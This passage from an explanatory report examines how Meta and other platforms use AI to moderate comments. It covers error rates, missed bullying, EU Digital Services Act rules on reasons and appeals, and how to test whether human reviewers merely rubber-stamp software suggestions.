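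The employees' claims need checking as well. Staff who handle complaints regularly see mistakes, so they can describe what goes wrong but not how often. Relabelling a random sample of removals from before and after the change would show whether mistakes had become more common, provided the labellers didn't know which system had made each decision. Records of how long corrections took would show whether help was as slow as the employees said.

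Slow help may also stem more from staff cuts than from the models' accuracy. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta cut about 10% of its whole workforce in May. Even if a better model makes fewer mistakes, users could wait longer because there are fewer people to correct them.

By Meta's own figures, the precision of its removals held steady or improved while language models took over about half the review requests. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, as Social Media Today reported. By the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But these figures are again averages over all content, and they end months before the employees spoke to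 the Guardian.

A precision of 91% also means that about nine removals in 100 are wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) makes the problem sound much smaller by comparing mistakes with everything people post. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items posted in a quarter. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed up to 200 million items in three months, though the real number may be far lower.

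### Many mistakes at once

A software fault can affect a whole platform within minutes, unlike the mistakes of a tired moderator, which happen one at a time. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

Even a brief mistaken suspension can do harm. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action, when the organisers needed it most. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing, but said the next day that its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. These systems don't judge comments, so the case isn't evidence of how well Meta detects insults.

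During Brazil's presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. It told the court that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Few commenters could go to court to get a person to review a deleted reply, so they depend on whatever appeal the platform offers everyone.

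### Missed attacks and the loss of human labels

Missed attacks are harder to count than wrongful removals, which at least produce complaints. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says in its bullying section that software has more trouble with bullying than with other violations because bullying is so personal, and that Meta therefore also relies on users' reports. Meta's estimate of how common bullying is leaves out many of the difficult cases, because it covers only content that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of context. It would not include a comment such as "Still here, Martin?", even if the same user had posted it many times.

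More abuse appears to be getting through, but the evidence doesn't show that automation is the cause. Social Media Today reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying, meaning detection before anyone reports a post, fell by 20% during 2025. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, describes a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta had loosened its rules and narrowed its use of automated detection in early 2025, before it began replacing reviewers with language models. Both changes could have left more abuse online even if the software had become more accurate.

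Errors are also harder to find when people make fewer of the decisions. YouTube said it needed human review both to train its software and to check it. If people stop reading even the content that the software flags, the company loses its record of false positives as well as misses.

Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. This could hide some of what its removal system misses. If the removal system missed 300 of 1,000 sarcastic attacks, and the measurement system failed to detect 200 of those 300, Meta would count only 100 misses.

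Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Meta's estimate of nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025 after the company changed how it trained reviewers, although the amount of nudity may not have changed. Any large change in who or what labels content can create a false trend, so before a platform switches from people to a new system, it should have both label the same random sample for a while.

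### The case for letting software decide

The most obvious advantage of automated removal is speed. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020 had no views. If software removes an insult that quickly, the person it targets never sees it and nobody joins in.

The volume of comments on the largest platforms is also a serious obstacle to human review. YouTube removed about 23 million comments a day that spring. At six seconds each, the pace of Wei and colleagues' annotator, reading only the removed comments would have taken about 4,800 people working eight hours a day. Reading the comments that stayed up as well would have taken many more.

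That argument is much weaker for a newspaper. In the test by Yue and Vance, the small classifier Detoxify would have flagged about 460 of 12,000 daily comments. One moderator could read those in about 46 minutes at six seconds each, or in a little over two hours at the 18 seconds that Snapchat's moderators took. Letting software delete them unread would therefore save a newspaper a few hours of work a day at most.

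Automation also spares people from reading abuse. Dupré notes the criticism of SAMA, a contractor whose poorly paid workers in Africa reviewed some of the worst material on Meta's platforms. In the HateBuffer experiment, softening the wording of hateful comments did not protect reviewers' mood, so keeping people away from the worst comments may be the only reliable protection. However, automation is probably better suited to graphic violence than to personal attacks, because most personal attacks are milder and a moderator is more likely to need the context.

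Software can also be more consistent than a team of moderators, who often disagree with one another, because a fixed classifier always gives the same comment the same score. But its errors are consistent too, and the audits of dialect and identity words show that they can fall repeatedly on the same groups.

A site that holds suspect comments until a moderator approves them gets most of the speed of automated removal while leaving the final decision to a person, but this is little help to a platform with 23 million removals a day. Such a platform could still let software handle spam and reserve human review for harassment, quotations and other cases where the software often fails.

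### Reasons and the right to complain

York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, accept that platforms will keep using automation and argue that accountability must keep pace with it. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and begin with leaked Meta documents about mistakes in the company's automated detection of terrorist content. Their position is compatible with most of the case for automation, since a platform can remove comments quickly and still explain its decisions, publish its error rates and correct its mistakes.

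Platforms often disclose little about their automated systems voluntarily. Wallace cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how these systems work or how they test them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of it compulsory:

- Under Article 17, a service that removes or hides a user's content must normally give that user reasons. It must say whether it used automation to make the decision or to find the content.
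- Article 15 requires regular public reports on moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language.
- Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform can't decide them by automated means alone.

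The Act therefore allows software to remove a comment on its own, but a person must be involved if the writer complains. Small companies are exempt from the duties on reports and complaints. A newspaper's comment section may also fall outside the complaint rules because, under the Act's introductory text, comments on a news site could count as a minor feature of the publication rather than an online platform.

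The reporting rule also doesn't specify which measure of accuracy a company must use, so companies can publish uninformative figures. Wei and colleagues showed with their ten-word list that a filter can miss most toxic comments and still have high accuracy. Separate figures for each language are more promising, since they could help test the Meta employees' claim that the systems do worse outside English. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company moved its own reports to a half-yearly schedule to match its duties under the Act.

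It is less clear how well appeals work in practice. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta was deleting accounts by mistake and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if software rejects many appeals before they reach a person. To find out, an auditor would need to know how many appeals Meta receives, how many a person reads and how many succeed at each stage.

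The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation, is examining for the first time how the company disables accounts. Meta has also said it will ask the Board for feedback on the move to AI enforcement.

### When a person approves almost everything

A platform could meet a requirement for human involvement by having an employee click "approve" on each of the software's suggestions. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the employee is checking the suggestions. If the software makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong, a careful reviewer who rejects those 50 has the same 95% approval rate as a reviewer who rejects 50 at random.

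| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 0 | 47 or 48 |

Both reviewers approve 95%, but only the careful one is correcting the software. Most reviewers will fall between the two. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, fewer than half of the people who saw a single wrong suggestion chose the right law.

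A very high approval rate is more suspicious for appeals than for ordinary flags, because the software is more often wrong in appealed cases. YouTube reversed half of the appealed removals in the second quarter of 2020. If those reversals were right, a reviewer who upheld 98% of the appealed removals would have been wrong about nearly half of the appeals.

A site can test its reviewers by adding suggestions it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject, much as the Wikipedia researchers tested their annotators. The planted mistakes should include the kinds that software makes, such as flagging a quoted insult or a joke between friends, because otherwise a reviewer who catches only obvious errors would look more reliable than they are. Reviewers also need enough time to open the thread and the authority to overrule the software.
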